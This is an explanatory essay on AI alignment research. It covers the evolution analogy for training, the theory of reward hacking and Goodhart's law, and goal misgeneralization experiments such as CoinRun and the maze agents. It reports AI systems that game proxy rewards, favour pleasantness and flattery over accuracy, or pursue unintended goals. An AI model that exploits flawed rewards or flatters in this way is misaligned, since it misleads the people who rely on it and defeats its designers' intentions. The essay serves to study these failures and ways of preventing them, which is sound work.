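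The example of bacteria strengthens the objection. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote will spread when its neighbours are vulnerable to the poison. When the neighbours are immune, making the poison wastes energy, so selection favours strains that don't make it. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait under given conditions, and the favoured trait can reverse when those conditions change. In contrast, the Go-playing program AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout its training, even though its tactics changed as its opponents improved.

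This undermines the picture of a species that had one assignment and abandoned it. But a defender of the analogy pointed out that the argument doesn't need that picture. Some drives, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, are only loosely tied to particular behaviours. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, in an instant by evolutionary standards, people understood microbes, manufactured vaccines and wiped out smallpox, which was entirely new behaviour produced by the same old drives. The critic of the single-goal picture answered that ancient people would have understood why anyone would want to end a disease, and would probably have cheered. If an AI's drives led it to new behaviour in such a recognisable way, we might be pleased with the result.

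Others count the human story as a success for evolution, since people are numerous and many deliberately have children. They judge the species as a whole, so whether one person uses condoms is irrelevant. But the record so far fits many possible goals. For example, it fits "make copies of these DNA molecules" and "make copies of this information in any medium" equally well. If people one day moved their minds into computers and gave up DNA, they would fail completely at the first goal but might do very well at the second. The music app's evenings were similarly ambiguous, since they fit both playing quiet songs and playing songs the listener enjoys.

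### The book and the dogs

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", they argue that natural selection optimized people purely for reproduction, yet people happily use contraception, so developers who grow an AI by gradient descent shouldn't expect it to want what they trained it for. This repeats the bolder part of what Yudkowsky said on Bankless, that we should normally expect a mismatch.

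Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. This complaint is fair about the forecast. Natural selection can't show how often AI training goes wrong, because it is only one process and differs from AI training in ways that might matter a great deal.

One critic of the chapter proposed selective breeding as a closer comparison. A dog breeder chooses both which animals reproduce and the environment they must do well in, much as a developer chooses the texts and tasks a model learns from. Over about ten thousand years, dogs developed stronger hormonal responses to human faces than wolves, along with smaller adrenal glands and lower resting cortisol, a stress hormone. Many modern breeds rarely attack anyone without provocation. Judging dogs by their inclusive genetic fitness in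 any possible environment means testing them for something no breeder was aiming for.

Breeding also resembles AI training in that breeders and AI developers can both change what they favour. The lifetime mapping leaves this out, because parents can't rewire their child's reward circuits, which sometimes make it feel good to bully or deceive.

In the dialogue, Doomimir gives two counterexamples. When experimenters selected for small insect populations, the insects evolved to eat larvae rather than to breed less. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia blames the breeders for not thinking carefully about what they were selecting for. She has a point about the hens, since comparing whole coops would remove the advantage of aggression. But a breeder has to foresee the problem or discover it after breeding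 aggressive hens.

Simplicia's better argument is that developers can guide an AI much more closely than natural selection guides a creature. Natural selection depends only on which genes spread, so a creature may end up with whatever drives were easiest to evolve. Developers can supply billions of examples of the exact output they want, which leaves far fewer ways to fit them all. Doomimir answers that this may still not be enough. If a good future requires 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals, only about one possibility in 10³⁰ would do, and making a model behave in more humanlike ways might supply only a few of those bits. Simplicia doubts that so much precision is needed. Neither of them has a way to measure how much is needed, and evolution can't provide one.

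The critic who proposed the dog comparison also acknowledged that dogs bred to be far more intelligent than people might replace us with ideal owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human does. In a kennel, the goals "be good to people" and "have good owners" lead to nearly the same behaviour, because no dog can manufacture an owner. The breeder's control over the kennel doesn't determine what the dogs would do with powers that none of them had while she was choosing which to breed.

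### Two gaps

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, rejects the evolution analogy but is less reassured than Pope by the comparison between AI training and learning within a human lifetime. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to code that programmers write. Programmers may use an automatic search to tune some settings, but their work still differs from evolution because they design most of the inner learning algorithm and can read it.

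He later replaced evolution with a demigod named Ev, who intelligently designed the human brain and body. Suppose Ev wants people to have many descendants, so she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a reward function with sensible parts, such as pleasure in sweet food and pain from injury. Two things can then go wrong. The reward may fail to match what Ev wants, as it does once people can buy ice cream. A person may also come to want something other than reward. For example, someone who has never taken heroin can know it would feel wonderful and still refuse it because she cares about her children and her work.

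Ev isn't blind and doesn't need millions of generations, so most of Pope's objections to the comparison with evolution don't apply to her. But her reward function can still fail to match her purpose if she didn't foresee the shop. She is most like a developer who sets a reward, lets a system learn without supervision for a long time, and comes back to see what it has become. A developer who checks and retrains the system every week is in a better position than Ev.

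Yudkowsky's conclusion that optimizing for a quantity does not guarantee a system that wants that quantity holds whether AI training is compared to evolution or to a person's lifetime. People's indifference to their genes supports it in the first case, and the woman who refuses heroin supports it in the second. His forecast that a mismatch is the normal outcome for AI does not hold, because it relies on the comparison to evolution and on a single case, human evolution, with several features that AI developers can avoid.

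If training an AI resembles the learning a person does within a lifetime, Pope's advice to reward only good actions protects developers against wrong rewards during training. It also protects them against new situations if they keep supervising the system as it learns, but it helps them less with a system they train once and then release.

Pope's strongest point also limits what his own side can conclude from people's taste for ice cream. If modern people are a fresh training run, their tastes show nothing about how a finished system behaves in a new situation, so they give no more reason for confidence than for alarm. The human story has no close counterpart to the music app that plays lullabies on a morning run, even though its parameters are frozen and every past reward was correct. To find out how often trained networks behave like that, researchers have to train some and test them in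 new situations.

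## What does reinforcement-learning theory say when the reward is only a proxy?

In reward misspecification, the reward function scores the wrong thing highly. This is a simpler failure than the music app's, which went wrong in the morning even though its reward was correct on every evening of training. Pope's claim that standard RL explains proxy goals is strongest for reward misspecification, because the field has exact definitions of the problem, theorems about how often it arises, and some methods for limiting the damage.

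### Three foods

Suppose a forager chooses one food at each meal. Pleasure is the proxy reward, and nutrition is the intended goal.

| Food | Pleasure (proxy reward) | Nutrition (intended goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Berries | 2 | 2 |
| Meat | 3 | 3 |
| Ice cream | 6 | 1 |

When the only foods available are berries and meat, a forager who maximises pleasure also maximises nutrition by choosing meat. When a shop opens and sells ice cream, the forager switches to it, which raises pleasure from 3 to 6 and lowers nutrition from 3 to 1. The shop changes the forager's options but not its reward function.

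Anyone who knows the menu and the pleasure column can predict the switch to ice cream. The nutrition column is needed only to see that the switch is a failure. Pope called the taste for ice cream predictable in this sense. The prediction assumes that the forager tries ice cream often enough to learn how much pleasure it gives. It also requires the table's ice cream row, which nobody could have filled in by watching foragers eat berries and meat.

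*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Suppose a forager uses pleasure as a proxy for nutrition, and its ordinary meals are 50 per cent berries, 49 per cent meat and 1 per cent ice cream. The correlation between pleasure and nutrition across those meals is about 0.62, and without the ice cream it is 1. These correlations can be falsely reassuring, because maximizing pleasure means eating only ice cream, which gives nutrition of 1, compared with an average of 2.48 for the ordinary diet.

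### Can a proxy be safe?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to the detail that any score leaves out. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. But losing detail can be harmless, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number may still rank everything a particular task requires. We need a definition of a safe proxy to tell when this happens.

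Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied one. Write J₁(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) for its true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, as the change from meat to ice cream does. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

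Their example of a safe proxy is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though that is worse for the owner. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as together they don't outweigh any single detail that remains. To check this, the designer has to know how much the missing details matter.

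The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most RL policies assign probabilities to actions, which rules out nearly all unhackable pairs of rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the available policies include an "open set", roughly a region where the action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, then a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

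We can see why by representing diets of the three foods as points in a triangle, with a single food at each corner and mixed diets inside. Average pleasure and average nutrition each rise steadily in some direction across the triangle. Unless the two directions are the same, a small step from any point inside the triangle can increase pleasure while reducing nutrition.

This makes unhackability a very strict standard. Suppose ice cream gave a pleasure of only 1.5. Pleasure would then rank the three foods correctly, and a forager who maximised it would eat only meat. Pleasure and nutrition would still be a hackable pair, because a diet of 45 per cent meat and 55 per cent ice cream gives more pleasure than berries alone (2.175 against 2) but less nutrition (1.9 against 2). Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't remove such pairs of policies, though it can make the losses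 tiny. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

A definition of catastrophe that counts every loss can't separate minor mistakes from disasters. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes measuring harm against what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. By that measure, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but only a little.

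The theorem needs few assumptions. The world must have finitely many states and actions, and the reward must depend only on the current state and action. The theorem holds however the world responds to actions. But it compares every pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would move between.

For a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy exists for any true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often each takes each action in each state. The old menu of only berries and meat breaks this condition because a diet is then just a percentage of meat. A proxy that prefers either food must rank all diets either in the same order as nutrition does or in the reverse order. Even where the condition holds, the proof constructs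 the safe proxy by adjusting the true reward, so it offers little to a designer who can't write the true reward down.

The same paper proves a similar result for planners that have the right reward but a mistaken model of the world. On large sets of policies, the model's mistakes are almost always exploitable, and in this case a finite set of policies gives no general guarantee.

### Why a proxy can help before it harms

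Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RL, it usually means that training on a proxy improves the true reward for a while and then reduces it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) using the geometry of the triangle, which becomes a many-sided solid with flat faces in larger problems.

Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. Eventually some probability falls to zero, which puts the policy on a face of the solid. The policy can then only slide along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

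The angle for the forager's menu is about 136 degrees, so nutrition falls from the first step when the forager starts with an even mix of the three foods. If the berries are replaced with grass, which gives no pleasure and no nutrition, the angle is about 71 degrees, and nutrition rises before it falls.

| Stage of training | Grass | Meat | Ice cream | Pleasure | Nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
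| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Grass runs out | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

At first the forager gains by swapping grass for ice cream, which provides some nutrition. Once it has no grass left to swap, it can get more pleasure only by giving up meat.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They drew a true reward at random and blended it by degrees with a second random reward to make a series of proxies. In 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases, the true reward ended below its peak. The effect was neither rare nor universal in these tests, but real designers don't draw their rewards at random. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues had earlier built proxies by hand for nine settings, and that five of them led to reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating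 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues for three ways a proxy can be wrong: it can weigh the right things wrongly, measure something other than the intended thing, or measure the right thing over too narrow a range.

The geometry yields a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. At each stage, the designer calculates the policy's gain in proxy reward per unit of distance it moves through the solid, and stops when this falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. On the grass menu, the gain halves when the grass runs out. Since sin 30° is one half, a designer who sets θ anywhere between 30 and 90 degrees stops there, with nutrition at its peak of 1.67. A designer who sets θ at 20 degrees continues until the diet is pure ice cream.

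In the simulations, where the experimenters knew the angle θ, the rule prevented every such fall. It also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall. The designer never has to identify the flaw in the proxy, but does have to find θ, which is difficult. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, but experts who had judged only berries and meat would have put the angle at zero.

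Other researchers explain Goodhart's law through rare events. They treat a proxy score as the true value plus an error and study what happens when an optimizer keeps only the highest scorers. If huge errors are much rarer than huge true values, the highest scorers are good. If huge errors are more common than huge true values, the top scores come mostly from errors, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that further selection becomes useless or even harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the errors are unrelated to the true value, and finds that this doesn't change the outcome when extreme values of both are very rare. A designer who wants to use these results has to know how often the proxy is wildly wrong, which is hard to estimate because examples are scarce almost by definition.

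### Means mistaken for ends

Rewarding the box-opening agents for a step towards their goal helped them learn, but rewarding such steps can also go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the reward for the step is small.

In the example, an agent starts in a common state that gives no reward. At each step that it tries to leave, it has only a small probability ε of moving to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

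With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, the best any policy can do. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible. Suppose the designer scores the intermediate state at +1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. A full cycle then earns 101 in 102 steps, slightly less than 1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns exactly 1, so an agent that maximises this proxy stays there. An error of 2 points, when the goal is worth 100, moves the agent from the best policy to the worst.

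In RL, the value of a state means the reward an agent can expect from there onwards, as opposed to the reward it gets in the state itself. Marklund and colleagues define confusion between the two as a proxy that blends them:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

With the numbers above, a blend that is 3 per cent value is enough to trap the agent. By their theorem, however small β is, some large M and small ε produce the worst outcome.

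When designers learn a reward from people's choices, they can confuse what people value for its own sake with what they value for its results. For example, Alice may pick vegetables over ice cream because she prefers the taste, or she may dislike the taste but want to be healthy. The usual method for learning from comparisons assumes that she weighs only the rewards within each option. If she also weighs where each option leads, the learned reward for eating vegetables can include the value of the health she expects later. Marklund and colleagues prove that under this model of choice, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

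Ibarz and colleagues had seen something similar in 2018, when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent climbed there and stayed. This fits the theory well, because finishing the level ends the game while the top rung is always available. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to later work.

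RL theory also has a remedy for one form of this mistake. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward progress without changing which policies are best. In the simplest case, the designer gives the agent a bonus for moving to a more promising state and subtracts the same amount when it moves back, so the agent gets nothing extra for waiting in the promising state. This prevents the failure when designers add the bonus themselves. When the bonus is hidden inside a reward learned from Alice's choices, they must first separate what she enjoys from what she expects.

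### Which flaw will the system exploit?

A designer would like to know in advance which weakness a system will find. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a way to calculate it, adapted from the economics of paying employees by performance. In their model, a system divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. The designer gives quality i a true weight wᵢ, the reward gives it rᵢ (zero if the reward ignores it), and λ is the degree to which the reward, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. The distortion index for that quality is

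Dᵢ = λ × rᵢ / wᵢ + (1 − λ)

Suppose a designer wants an assistant to be accurate, pleasant and open about its doubts, and gives each quality a weight of 1. The reward instead gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, pleasantness 1.5 and openness 0. If λ is 0.8, the indices are 0.6, 1.4 and 0.2. If each quality also improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the assistant puts about 15 per cent of its effort into accuracy, 83 per cent into pleasantness and 2 per cent into openness, whereas the designer wanted a third for each.

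This predicts which way the behaviour will lean. But the prediction requires the true weights, which Wang and Huang suggest getting from experts or user surveys. A designer who has those weights can often use them to correct the reward instead. The prediction also requires a complete list of qualities. All the qualities that the reward ignores share the same lowest index, so the index can't show which of them will cause trouble. Wang and Huang's examples, flattery and padded answers, were already familiar when they wrote.

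The number of qualities a reward needs to cover grows quickly for systems that use tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Wang and Huang prove that if a fixed share of these pairs matter and the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities that the reward covers shrinks towards zero as tools are added.

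### How much must the designer tell the system?

Neither Simplicia nor Doomimir, the debaters in *The Standard Analogy*, could measure how precisely an AI's goals must match human purposes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower limit for one kind of system, a very capable one that maximises a fixed reward based purely on outcomes:

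bits needed ≥ (1/p) × d(v, q)

The left side is the information a proxy must carry about the true reward for the result to be safe. On the right, v is the lowest result that counts as safe, and q is slightly above what the system would achieve on average by maximising a reward unrelated to the true one. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The last term, p, is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. When p is small, the designer has to convey a long list of acceptable outcomes, because most will turn out to be unreachable.

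With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. If q is instead one in 2¹⁰⁰, which matches Doomimir's guess of 100 bits, the limit is about 49 million bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least 49 million choices, which is a lot but not obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues reach a far more pessimistic conclusion for an agent that runs a company's software, because they assume that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

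The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting the system treat similar outcomes alike, and argues that the list of outcomes may stay just as long. Human preferences probably have much more pattern than either version allows, which would reduce the information needed.

They also prove that weaker optimization can make a poor proxy useful. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited degree of optimization give a better expected result than acting with no information, however few bits the designer can convey. This is consistent with what Karwowski and colleagues found about the value of stopping early, but it doesn't identify which proxy to use or how much to optimize it.

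### Requirements held back for testing

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (October 2026) proposed that designers write many separate requirements instead of looking for one reward that captures the whole intention. Each requirement would have its own test situations, measure of error and limit on acceptable error. The system trains on some of the requirements, and the designer then checks it on others it has never met. If it passes, there is reason to think it has learned what the requirements have in common.

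The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. The car can improve its average imitation score by matching people more closely on wide, empty roads while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. If empty roads and hazards have separate requirements, then once the car drives acceptably on empty roads, further improvement there adds nothing and can't make up for hitting something.

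The proposal comes with a guarantee about testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each violation from 0 to 1 by squaring the amount by which the error exceeds its limit. The test estimates how much worse the average score is across all the requirements than across those used in training. To estimate this difference to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, their simplest method needs 3,506 newly drawn requirements and about 70,000 test examples. The guarantee holds for any system, however complicated, as long as training finishes before the test. The test lets a designer detect a bad proxy without having predicted it, although writing thousands of independent requirements would be hard work.

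The guarantee covers only the population from which the designer drew the requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing that population well remains an open problem. Suppose a designer had set dietary requirements for the forager, trained it on those for energy and protein, and held back those for vitamins. The held-back tests would have exposed the problem if ice cream had been available, but the forager would have passed every test if all the requirements had concerned meals of berries and meat.

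## Why can a system learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

If a forager has only ever encountered berries and meat, we can't tell from its meals whether it is pursuing nutrition or pleasure, even if the designer scores every meal correctly. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct throughout training, but the system competently pursues a goal other than the intended one in new situations. Pope's advice not to reward bad actions doesn't address such cases.

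To distinguish goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward, we can score the system's failed behavior with the reward function that trained it. The score is low if the system has misgeneralized and high if it is exploiting a flaw in the reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it.

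### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the game, and nothing else earns points. In the paper's version, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

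They trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, giving it only the pixels on the screen. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common refinement of the policy-gradient rule that limits how much each update can change the policy. The trained agent reached the coin reliably. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach and tested the agent without further training. It still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

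*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the reward was correct in a strict sense, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often the agent would have missed a coin that it couldn't see. It missed visible coins less often than that, so the coin influenced it slightly.

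They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made the failure much rarer, and increasing the share reduced it further. The original 100,000 levels had varied in almost every other way, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to run right. To find out, the experimenters made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. But PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and so helps to supply the baseline b in the policy-gradient rule. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was there made no discernible difference. One training run with one reward had therefore produced two different proxies, running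 right in the policy and reaching the wall in the critic.

In another experiment, an agent in a maze earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying. Like the agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it treated a means as an end, but it had never been rewarded for collecting keys.

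*Institutional AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in another setting, where an agent was supposed to visit spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following a red expert. When experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner anyway, despite signs that it was losing reward.

To call any of this a wrong *goal*, someone has to distinguish it from mere incompetence. Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing two explanations of the path τ that a system takes:

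p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the system is an "agent" pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability if the system is a "device" that responds to what is in front of it by fixed rules, averaged over many such rules. A system has misgeneralized if, in the new situation, the left side is larger and the system's reward is low. They tried this on paths they generated in a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random until it happened on a familiar route had a probability of 0.07.

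The test is hard to apply to anything as large as CoinRun because there are too many possible goals to average over. Marklund and colleagues note in their paper on catastrophic performance that the test also doesn't specify how low "low reward" has to be.

### When two goals fit every training level

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the underlying logic in general terms. Let S be the set of situations available for training, U the objective that the designer uses there, and Ũ some other objective. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if

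for every situation σ in S: the optimal policies under U are the optimal policies under Ũ

For the music app, S is the set of evenings, U is playing songs the listener enjoys, and Ũ is playing quiet songs. In CoinRun, U is touching the coin and Ũ is reaching the right-hand end.

Ambiguity does no harm if the two goals agree everywhere else too. Friedl and colleagues say that Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, in some situation, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. They prove that if training may produce any agent that performs optimally on S, it may produce one that pursues Ũ in new situations. This is because an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is also optimal under U throughout S, so its performance there doesn't rule it out. Neither more evenings of data nor a more accurate measure of enjoyment would help the music app.

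The result shows only what may happen. It assumes a training method that does not favour any agent over others that do equally well, and no real method is like that. The definition also compares only the best policies, so two ambiguous goals could still give different scores to clumsy behaviour, which might push learning towards one of them early on. Such differences hardly arise in CoinRun, because reaching the end of the level and touching the coin happen together in training. Both goals therefore give practically every run the same score, however clumsy it is, so something other than reward has to determine which goal the agent learns.

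### What breaks the tie

Inductive bias is any basis a learning method has for choosing between generalizations, other than consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes this definition from Mitchell (1980), who argued that every learner needs such a bias because the examples alone are never enough to determine one generalization. The definition doesn't mention reward, and it applies equally well to a program that sorts photographs.

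In the policy-gradient rule, the bias enters through ∇ log π, which depends on how the network turns pixels into actions. The other factor, R − b, is the same in CoinRun whether we think of the goal as the coin or the end of the level.

Suppose a very simplified agent decides whether to run right by adding up two signals, each with a weight that starts at zero. The scenery has strength 1, and the coin, which takes up few pixels, has strength 0.2. Every time running right pays off, the learning rule raises each weight in proportion to its signal's strength, so the scenery's weight grows five times as fast. A signal's influence on the decision is its weight times its strength, so the scenery has 25 times as much influence as the coin. If someone then puts the coin on the left, the agent still runs right. If the strengths had been swapped, the same rewards would have produced an agent that goes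 for the coin.

Real networks are far more complicated, but Langosco and colleagues expect them to behave similarly. They suggest that a system tends to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or gives the system something to aim for more often. They conclude that goal misgeneralization "depends mostly" on inductive bias, since nearly every realistic task has varied training situations and proxies that fit them.

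They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so it couldn't rely on position. They then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated that preference by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that shrinking the picture to the network's input size in the original test made the line vanish about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they fixed this flaw, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

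Their explanation is that the network receives separate red, green and blue images. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both the red and green images, and an agent can learn to find it in either. An agent that relies on the red image can't see a green line, so it goes for the gem. An agent that relies on the green image can see both objects, and presumably some of these agents go for the line because its shape is familiar.

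To check this, they removed the background patterns and offered 100 agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. All had the same training procedure and reward, and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and which levels it meets. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of colour picture explains much of the apparent preference for colour, but not all.

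Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the random seed. Only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who tested a few dozen agents would probably have concluded that this training procedure never produces that goal.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the 2022 result. They attribute this preference to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, which are designed for images. But the 2022 agents also used convolutional networks and PPO, so the type of network alone isn't enough to predict the bias. Brown and Young's agents saw smaller mazes at a higher resolution, which may have made the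 shapes easier to recognise.

An agent's earlier training also biases what it learns. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. After the second stage, the agents still placed some value on features of the first object, even when those features were no longer related to reward. If the two objects shared a feature, such as redness, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second object. Two agents could therefore finish training on the same object with the same reward and still pursue different goals.

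The agents' preferences were also surprisingly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90 per cent of the pairs that they hadn't used to set the scores. Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between objects, so the reward can't fully explain why they did.

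### Average reward and worst-case regret

Moving a few coins fixed most of the problem in CoinRun, but the experimenters already knew which proxy they were trying to rule out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a training method can find levels that rule out a proxy when the experimenters don't know the proxy in advance.

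In this model, a level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls short of the best possible reward for the true goal by more than a chosen amount, C. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and rises to β after deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

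Standard RL aims for the highest average reward over the training levels. In practice, training stops when the average is within some tolerance ε of the maximum. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average falls short of the maximum by at most α. If α is no greater than ε, the policy meets the stopping criterion, but after deployment it can fall short by more than β × C.

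Suppose 1 level in 100 has the coin away from the end, and an agent that runs to the end always misses it there.

| Policy | Reward on 99 ordinary levels | Reward on the odd level | Average reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, training by average reward accepts both policies. The last column separates them. Regret is the gap between the best reward that any policy could get on a level and the reward that this policy gets:

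regret(π, level) = best possible reward on the level − reward of π on the level

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. We can picture an adversary that searches for the level where the agent has the most room to improve, and an agent that trains on the levels the adversary finds. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps moving it until the agent stops ignoring it.

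Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that near-optimal training of this kind rules out the proxy. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that falls short of optimal play by at most ε on every level, and so on any mixture of those levels it meets after deployment. A policy that pursues the proxy can no longer count as near-optimal just because the odd level is rare, since the tolerance applies to each level separately.

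Maximising the worst-case reward doesn't work if some levels are impossible, such as one where the coin is walled in. Every policy gets 0 on that level, so they all have the same worst-case reward, and the objective doesn't favour policies that pursue the coin. The regret on that level is also 0, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses other levels.

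Finding the true worst case is usually too hard, so the experiments tested methods that approximate it. In three grid worlds, a mouse had to find cheese or open chests, and the experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels from none to all. The standard method, domain randomization, trains on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. It needed the following shares of distinguishing levels to generalize correctly.

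| World | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

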